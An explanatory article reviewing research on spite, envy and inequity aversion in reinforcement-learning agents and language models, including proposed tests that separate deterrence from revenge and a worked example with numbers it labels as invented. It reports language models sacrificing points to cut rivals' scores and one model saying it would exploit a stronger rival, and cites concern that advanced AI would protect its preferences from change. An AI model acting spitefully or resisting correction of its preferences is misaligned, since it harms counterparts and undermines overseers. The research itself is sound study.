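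Altruism seems to account for most of the improvement in Harvest. Pairs that put more weight on the other agent's reward lost less of their early success as training continued. Wei and colleagues also varied the strength of the fairness preference in groups of five. They saw no clear difference until they made the preference extremely strong, and even then the apples ran short.

The formula gives equal gains a higher score than unequal ones, but when agents expect to lose reward overall, it gives a higher score if the loss falls on one agent. Wei and colleagues calculate a score for positive returns and subtract a similar score for negative ones. With the settings they used for Cleanup, an agent's score is −5 when it and another agent each expect to lose 5. The score rises to −1.7 if the other agent expects to lose all 10, and to −0.02 if the agent itself does.

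The formula never rewards agents for losing more in total. But if fines are already pushing two agents toward negative returns, it gives them an incentive to let one of them take all the losses. A designer who wants fairness in a game with a 50-point fine should change how the formula handles negative returns. Wei and colleagues measured reward, equality and cleaning, but they don't report the number of fines, or harm to apple stocks separately from returns.

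### Changing the update instead of the reward

Kim and Sycara avoid choosing a single fixed mix. Their method, FCGrad, calculates two directions in which an agent could change its policy, one that would increase its own return and one that would increase the group's average. If the two are compatible, the agent follows a weighted combination. If they conflict, it compares the two expected returns:

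- An agent that expects less than the group average follows its own interest, after removing the part that would lower the group's return.
- An agent that expects more than the average follows the group's interest, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

An agent that is behind can therefore catch up, but not by learning to gain 1 by making a neighbour lose 2. It can still learn to gain 1 by making a neighbour lose 0.5, since that increases the total. Fining someone for no benefit lowers both returns, so both directions point away from it.

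The method may be slow to remove a harmful habit that benefits the agent. If a policy had only one adjustable number, the chance of taking a partner's coin, the agent would benefit from raising it and the group from lowering it, so removing the conflicting part would leave no change. Real policies have many parameters and more ways to adjust, but the example shows that harm can continue even when the method guarantees that neither the agent's return nor the group's will fall.

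Kim and Sycara proved that individual and group returns converge under certain assumptions, including that conflicts keep recurring during training. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. In their Cleanup experiments, agents trained with FCGrad collected about as much reward as agents trained on the collective return and divided it much more equally (a Gini coefficient of 0.22 versus 0.56). In Harvest, FCGrad agents collected more reward than agents trained with the other methods. Inequity-averse agents divided reward slightly more equally there (0.087 versus 0.093) but collected less.

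They also tested FCGrad in the coin game, where an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1 and makes the other lose 2. Equality and harm can increase together in their version, because 15 of every 16 coins are green on average, which gives the green agent a large advantage. If each agent collects only its own colour, green gets 15 and red gets 1. If red takes 3.5 of the green coins on average, each gets 4.5. The returns are then equal, but green has lost 7 in penalties and the total has fallen from 16 to 9.

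FCGrad brought the two agents to almost equal returns, with a Gini coefficient of 0.01. Kim and Sycara describe the fair solution as the green agent giving up some coins to the red one. Under the definition used here, red harms green each time it picks up one of those coins, because green loses 2 reward. Each such harm would improve a fairness score until the two agents' returns were equal. Kim and Sycara reported returns and fairness scores but not who took which coins, so a reader can't tell how much of the equality came from these harms.

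## Testing whether punishment is deterrence or spite

An agent may fine over-eaters because this deters them, leaving it more apples later, or because their losses directly raise its transformed reward. A researcher can separate these explanations by changing the game so that a fine still takes reward from its target but can no longer bring the punisher any apples.

Spite can take several forms. A vengeful agent values losses to an agent that has done something specific, such as emptying a cluster. An envious agent values losses to any agent that is ahead of it. An agent with a constant negative weight on others' reward, such as a linear SVO of −15°, values any other agent's loss at any time.

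A trained agent may keep fining out of habit, so researchers should measure fining twice after each change, first immediately with the policy frozen, then after more training under the new conditions. The first measurement shows what triggers the fining, and the second shows what sustains it.

### Six changes to the game

The first five changes leave the transformed reward switched on.

An experimenter can remove any future interaction by ending the episode soon after the encounter and replacing the target before the next one. The agent must be able to see how many steps remain, or it can't respond. With training, an agent that fines to deter should stop, while one that fines out of envy should change only slightly. For example, in a group of five, a punisher might have an α of 5, no penalty for being ahead and a decay factor of 0.9, and be level with everyone except the target. Fining then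 benefits the punisher if the target is more than 3.1 ahead in the middle of an episode, or more than 3.8 ahead on the final step.

An experimenter can make the harm invisible to the target by subtracting the fine from its score but leaving it out of what the target observes and the reward it learns from. The punisher still sees the target's smoothed reward fall. The fine no longer deters, because the target can't learn from it, but a spiteful punisher gains as much as before. This works only with fines, since an agent in time-out can't keep playing as if nothing had happened.

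Pairing an agent with scripted partners tests how it responds when its target reforms. One partner strips clusters of apples for the first half of the episode, then starts sparing the last apple. Another strips clusters throughout. An agent that punishes to deter should stop fining the first partner once it reforms and eventually give up on the second. An envious agent will fine either partner for as long as that partner has more reward than it does.

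A researcher can separate envy from revenge by giving one agent 10 units of unearned reward and having it harvest carefully from then on. That agent has done nothing to avenge or deter, but an envious agent has reason to fine it. This reason fades as the smoothed reward decays. In the group of five just described, it lasts only about 11 steps, so the researcher has to look early or keep renewing the gift. It is also useful to test an agent that has just emptied a cluster but has a lower smoothed reward than the punisher, because a fine could then be revenge or deterrence but not envy.

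The test increases the shooter's penalty for firing while keeping the target's loss at 50. The penalty at which the agent stops firing shows what it gained by firing. If it fires to gain apples, this threshold depends on how many apples each hit brings. The threshold can instead be calculated from the agent's reward formula if the agent values the target's loss.

The last change is to remove the transformed reward and continue training on the game reward alone. If the agent keeps fining others for a long time, the fines probably bring it apples. Fines that fade suggest spite, but less strongly, because the benefits of deterrence may come too late for the agent to connect them with firing.

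The table shows what each motive predicts after further training.

| Change | Deterrence | Revenge | Envy | Constant negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No future interaction | Stops | Continues | Continues if the lead is large enough | Continues |
| Fine hidden from the target | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Target reforms but stays ahead | Stops | Stops, perhaps after a delay | Continues | Continues |
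| Careful agent ahead by luck | No fines | No fines | Fines | Fines |
| Higher fee | Stops when the fee exceeds the apples gained | Limit rises with the target's loss | Limit rises with the target's lead | Limit rises with the target's loss |
| Game reward only | May continue | Fades | Fades | Fades |

Some existing experiments each come close to one of the tests in the table. In Take apples, for example, the richer player was ahead only because of its starting position, and an agent that eats a costly orange mushroom cannot aim the damage at an offender. None of the experiments on learners described so far ran all the tests on one trained agent.

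### A worked example with invented numbers

Every rate in this example is invented. Agent A has the reward settings given above, and the other three agents have earned as much reward as A. A meets a scripted partner, B, 400 times in each condition, and the researcher counts how often A fires. The fee is 1 unless the table lists a different one.

| Condition | Fines per 100 encounters (invented) |
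|---|---|
| B has just emptied a cluster and is 6 ahead | 30 |
| The same, on the final step before B is replaced | 27 |
| The same, with the fine hidden from B | 29 |
| B reformed long ago but is still 6 ahead | 28 |
| B harvests carefully and is 6 ahead by luck | 26 |
| B has just emptied a cluster but is 2 behind | 4 |
| B is 6 ahead and the fee is 3 | 5 |
| B is 12 ahead and the fee is 3 | 27 |
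| B is 6 ahead, after further training on game reward alone | 3 |

With 400 encounters, a rate of 30 has a standard error of about 2.3, so the small differences among the first five rows could be chance, but the drop to 4 is too large for that. A hardly ever fines an over-eater that is behind, which counts against revenge, and it fines B just as often when B can't learn from the fine, which counts against deterrence.

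The largest fee A should accept rises with B's lead, which suggests envy. Over time, a fine saves A 12.5 for every unit of B's lead, while each unit of the fee subtracts 38.5, mostly because paying it puts A behind the other three. A should therefore fire only while the fee is below about a third of the lead. The limit is 1.9 when B is 6 ahead and 3.9 when B is 12 ahead, so at a fee of 3, A should fire in the second case but not the first. An agent protecting its own apples would have no reason to pay more just because B was further ahead.

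Real results may be less clear. If hiding the fine had cut the rate from 30 to 15, A would probably have been fining partly to deter. The standard error describes only this one trained agent, so a researcher would need to repeat the tests on agents trained with other random seeds.

### The same confusion in people

Psychologists have had to separate the same motives in people, because a cheat who gets punished has usually both caused a loss and come out ahead. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, separated the loss from the advantage by varying how much the cheat started with. The first player always had $0.70, and the second had $0.10, $0.30 or $0.70. The second player could take $0.20 from the first, who could then pay $0.10 to reduce the second player's money by $0.30. A theft always left the victim with $0.50,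 but the thief ended with $0.30, $0.50 or $0.90.

Raihani and McAuliffe recruited 560 people online, half of them as potential punishers. On average, 24.4% punished a partner who had stolen from them, and 11.7% punished a partner who had taken nothing. Theft increased punishment only when the thief ended up with more than the victim, and Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that inequity drives punishment and the loss itself does not. Their sample was small for ruling out an effect of the loss. Each of the six conditions had only about 47 potential punishers, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

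A much larger follow-up did find a separate effect of theft. In *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, Bone and Raihani recruited 4,912 people for a similar game. Half the victims could pay for fines that cost the target three times as much. For the others, a fine cost both sides the same amount, so it couldn't narrow the gap between them.

| | Fine takes three times the fee | Fine equals the fee |
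|---|---|---|
| Partner did not steal | 4% punished | 3% punished |
| Partner stole but did not end up ahead | 19% | 6% |
| Partner stole and ended up ahead | 34% | 10% |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain the right-hand column, because under it, paying a dollar to take a dollar never makes the punisher better off. Yet at that price, victims punished thieves significantly more often than they punished partners who had not stolen, so some of them seem to have wanted revenge. Envy also mattered. When the thief was ahead and fines were effective, punishers most often chose the fine that left both players with the same amount. When the thief was not ahead, they most often chose the harshest fine available.

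The players were anonymous and met only once, so no fine could improve a thief's later treatment of the victim. Bone and Raihani suggest that people may carry over feelings that evolved to deter cheats in repeated encounters. A trained agent might similarly carry over a habit of punishing that it learned in repeated encounters.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied punishment that neither envy nor deterring free riding explains well. Students in 16 cities played a contribution game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed gave every member 0.4. After each round, players could spend 1 token to fine another player 3. In Boston and Nottingham, players mostly punished those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had contributed as much or more.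 Before any fines, players who contribute more earn less than the others in their group, so these punishers had earned at least as much as their targets. Revenge for fines in earlier rounds is one likely reason for the punishment.

People also destroy others' money without having been wronged. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had groups of four earn money by betting, and gave some players an undeserved advantage. Players could then pay to "burn" one another's money anonymously, at prices from 0.02 to 0.25 per unit destroyed. Nearly two-thirds did so, and richer players tended to lose more. The fining beam's price is 0.02, the bottom of that range.

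Researchers still disagree about how much inequality alone motivates punishment. Marczyk argues in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* that earlier evidence for its role came from experiments with serious confounds. Designers should therefore vary what the punished agent did separately from how unequal the rewards are, with enough encounters to detect a modest effect of either.

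### How training might produce vengeful agents

Macé and colleagues argue that training could select for spite in several ways. Spite can make threats credible. If others believe that an agent will fight even at a loss to itself, they may give in to its demands. Spite can also raise an agent's rank, which helps it when designers keep whichever agent does best. If two agents each have 10 and one hits the other with the fining beam, the shooter drops to 9 but ranks first because the other drops to −40.

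An agent that imitates people may also learn their taste for retaliation. Macé and colleagues cite a review of psychological research which found that people deciding on a punishment attend more to whether it fits the offence than to whether it prevents future harm.

Suppose agents learn to cooperate because any defection would bring punishment for the rest of the game. If this deterrence works perfectly, nobody defects or gets punished, so training never teaches the agents to make the punishment milder. A simple wish to hurt defectors might also be easier to learn than a calculation of how much punishment is useful. Researchers who only watch these agents cooperate would see neither problem, so the tests need scripted offenders.

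The main danger is that spite weakens an agent's reason to avoid fighting. Suppose a conflict destroys 10 units of each side's reward. A selfish agent loses 10 by fighting, but one with a weight of −0.5 on the other's reward loses only 5. Macé and colleagues are worried about systems far more powerful than agents that collect apples. They focus on preferences because they expect an advanced AI to protect its preferences from change, so reducing spite early might have a lasting effect even if other parts of its training go wrong.

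One proposed remedy for spite is a more prosocial loss function, which rewards agents for benefiting others. Other proposals are to judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, replace zero-sum games in training, and filter spiteful examples out of human data.

Adding concern for others is a clumsy way to cancel envy. In a group of five, an α of 5 gives the agent a weight of −1.25 on the smoothed reward of each agent ahead of it. A constant bonus of 1.25 for each agent's smoothed reward would cancel that, but it would also apply when the agent was ahead, making it extremely generous. A designer who created the envy by setting α can lower α instead. The bonus makes more sense when the spite comes from imitation or selection, because then there is no α to lower.

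Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour to deter it, but not for the satisfaction of harming the offender. One of the open problems they list is developing good tests to tell these motives apart.

### Would less spiteful agents get worse deals?

An agent known to dislike conflict may face tougher demands. Macé and colleagues accept that reducing spite could expose AI systems that share human values to such demands, but they expect the effect to be small. Rivals may not know what shaped the agent's preferences, or may have already committed to a bargaining policy. They also think reducing spite will probably matter most where alignment has failed. In that case the system doesn't share human values, so people lose nothing if it gets worse deals. They consider the intervention only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

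Experiments on learners give mixed support to the first part of this reply. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, four selfish agents behaved very differently when the fifth was envious, so others can respond to an agent's spite. But they were responding to fines received over a long period of training, and they could not inspect the envious agent's reward formula. If a designer secretly set its α to zero, the others would probably keep their distance until they had learned that the fines had stopped. Rivals might therefore react too little to the change at first and take advantage of it later.

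Spite can also lead to worse outcomes. In the apparent feuds among Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, the fighters lost much more than a rival could have taken by eating their apples. An agent can defend itself without spite. Tang and colleagues' agents punished harmful actions without valuing the target's loss.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could also make them easier for selfish agents to exploit. This supports the worry about worse deals, though a model that always cooperates gives up deterrence as well as spite.

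None of these experiments tests bargaining directly. A researcher could train partners to divide apples with agents of many kinds, then remove one agent's envy without telling its partners. Their first offers to that agent would show how much its share depends on reputation, and their offers after further training would show how much they learn to take. Such experiments can't test the second part of the reply, because it concerns systems whose goals differ from what their designers intended.

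### Language models that give up points

In *neuralFOMO*, each language model chose one of four ways to allocate points. It was then told that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its answer. Finally, it saw an assumed choice by its rival and could change its answer again. The four status cues, four rival choices and 56 pairings gave 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables. Each cell below gives the model's own points first and its rival's second.

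| Option | "Constant" gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

In the first table, A leaves the model 2 points behind its rival, while the other options leave it 2 points ahead. If the model chooses B over A, it gives up 1 point to take 5 from the rival. This raises its utility under Fehr and Schmidt's formula if α exceeds β by more than 0.5. If it chooses C over B, it gives up 3 more points to take 3 more from the rival, and its lead stays the same. Inequity aversion can't explain that choice, so choosing C or D is better evidence of spite than choosing B.

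Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B in the first table and gave ethical reasons. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B usually chose B too, and called it fair. All three passed over A, which gives both sides more. B scores 0.42 out of 1 on the measure of lowering the rival's points, whatever reason the model gives, so the score can't distinguish a choice made for fairness from one made to stay ahead.

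As the gap increased, Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that took many points from its rival, even when it lost points itself. Qwen-3-30B switched from A to C after its rival made an aggressive move. In the first table, that switch gives up 4 points to take 8 from the rival. Grok-3-mini mostly chose options that favoured its own total, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash adjusted their choices to the rival's moves.

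Qwen switched on the final turn, when it could no longer influence its rival. This timing fits revenge, but it also fits an attempt to win, since the instructions presented the game as a 100-point evaluation. Telling the models that nobody would compare their scores would help separate these explanations.

The reasons that models give are unreliable. A DeepSeek model justified choosing D partly as a signal that it would not let its rival exploit it, although no turns remained. It also claimed that D would leave its rival one point ahead, but its own figures put DeepSeek one point ahead. Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote in a questionnaire that it would look for weaknesses to exploit in a model that outperformed it, yet it was not among the most destructive players. All eight models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the differences between them may not hold for newer models.

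### Fitting a utility function to choices

Economists estimate people's envy (α) and guilt (β) by finding the values that best explain their choices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did the same for GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. The model played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one player moving first, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs each, in 50 simulated sessions. Their formula adds a "Kantian" term for choosing as if the other player would choose the same way.

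| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight | 0.05 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 30% for people, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

The ultimatum game gave models a chance to harm someone at a loss to themselves. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get 10 points. When the proposer offered to keep 80 and give 20, GPT-4o rejected the offer in 4% of sessions and people in 12%. At 85 and 15, GPT-4o rejected it in 46% of sessions and people in 19%. Although GPT-4o showed less envy than people on average, it was more than twice as likely to reject the most unequal offer, which meant giving up 5 points to take 75 from the proposer.

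*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, cites the same project but reports a different envy value (α) for GPT-4o, 0.18. That value fits the published choices poorly. If we ignore noise and the small Kantian term, rejecting the 80–20 offer gives more utility than accepting it when α is above 0.17, so a model with an α of 0.18 should usually have rejected it. Lu and colleagues warn that their parameters summarise behaviour and don't recover the model's true preferences.

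Chen and colleagues propose using such estimates to check AI systems before deployment. An evaluator would run a system through economic games, fit its utility function, and test whether that function predicts the system's behaviour in new situations. Accredited auditors could do this without seeing a company's code. The auditors would keep changing the games' payoffs and descriptions to stop developers from training systems to play fairly only in a few well-known games.

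The formula needs more terms to detect spite, though, because it has parameters for envy and guilt but none for revenge. If a model harmed only those who had wronged it, those choices would be counted as envy or noise, much as people's choices were in the first theft experiment. To separate revenge from envy, an audit would need games in which the player who did the harm is behind and the player in the lead has harmed no one.

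### Training language models on social rewards

Training a model on a known reward avoids some of this guesswork. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. In the main runs, its opponent copied the model's previous move. They compared several rewards:

- the game reward alone, which taught the model to defect;
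- a "utilitarian" reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, which taught it to cooperate;
- a "deontological" reward, which subtracted 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated, and which the model learned to avoid almost completely.

They then tested the trained models in four other two-player games with new labels for the actions. The deontological model still hardly ever defected against an opponent that had cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where the pair earned most by defecting. It had apparently learned to pick the cooperative-looking action rather than to work out which action would raise the pair's total reward. If a model trained on an envious reward generalised as crudely, it might go on harming others in games where nobody was ahead of it.

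Tennant and colleagues also trained models for 500 episodes on game reward and then 500 on a moral reward. These models later played much like those trained on the moral reward throughout, which is encouraging for designers who want to remove a selfish habit. Testing whether punitive habits fade as easily would require starting with a reward that makes harm attractive and then switching to game reward. Tennant and colleagues did not try this schedule.

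*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to establish that the moral strategies generalise. Lu and colleagues tested transfer to a less similar task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples from economic games to create a self-interested version and a Kantian one, then had the models set prices for competing firms. When the prompt hinted at collusion, both versions priced above the competitive level, but the Kantian one did so by less. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version priced at the competitive level and the Kantian one priced well below it. Undercutting by that much lowers both firms' profits, so it would look like spite to anyone who saw only the profits, even though customers benefit.
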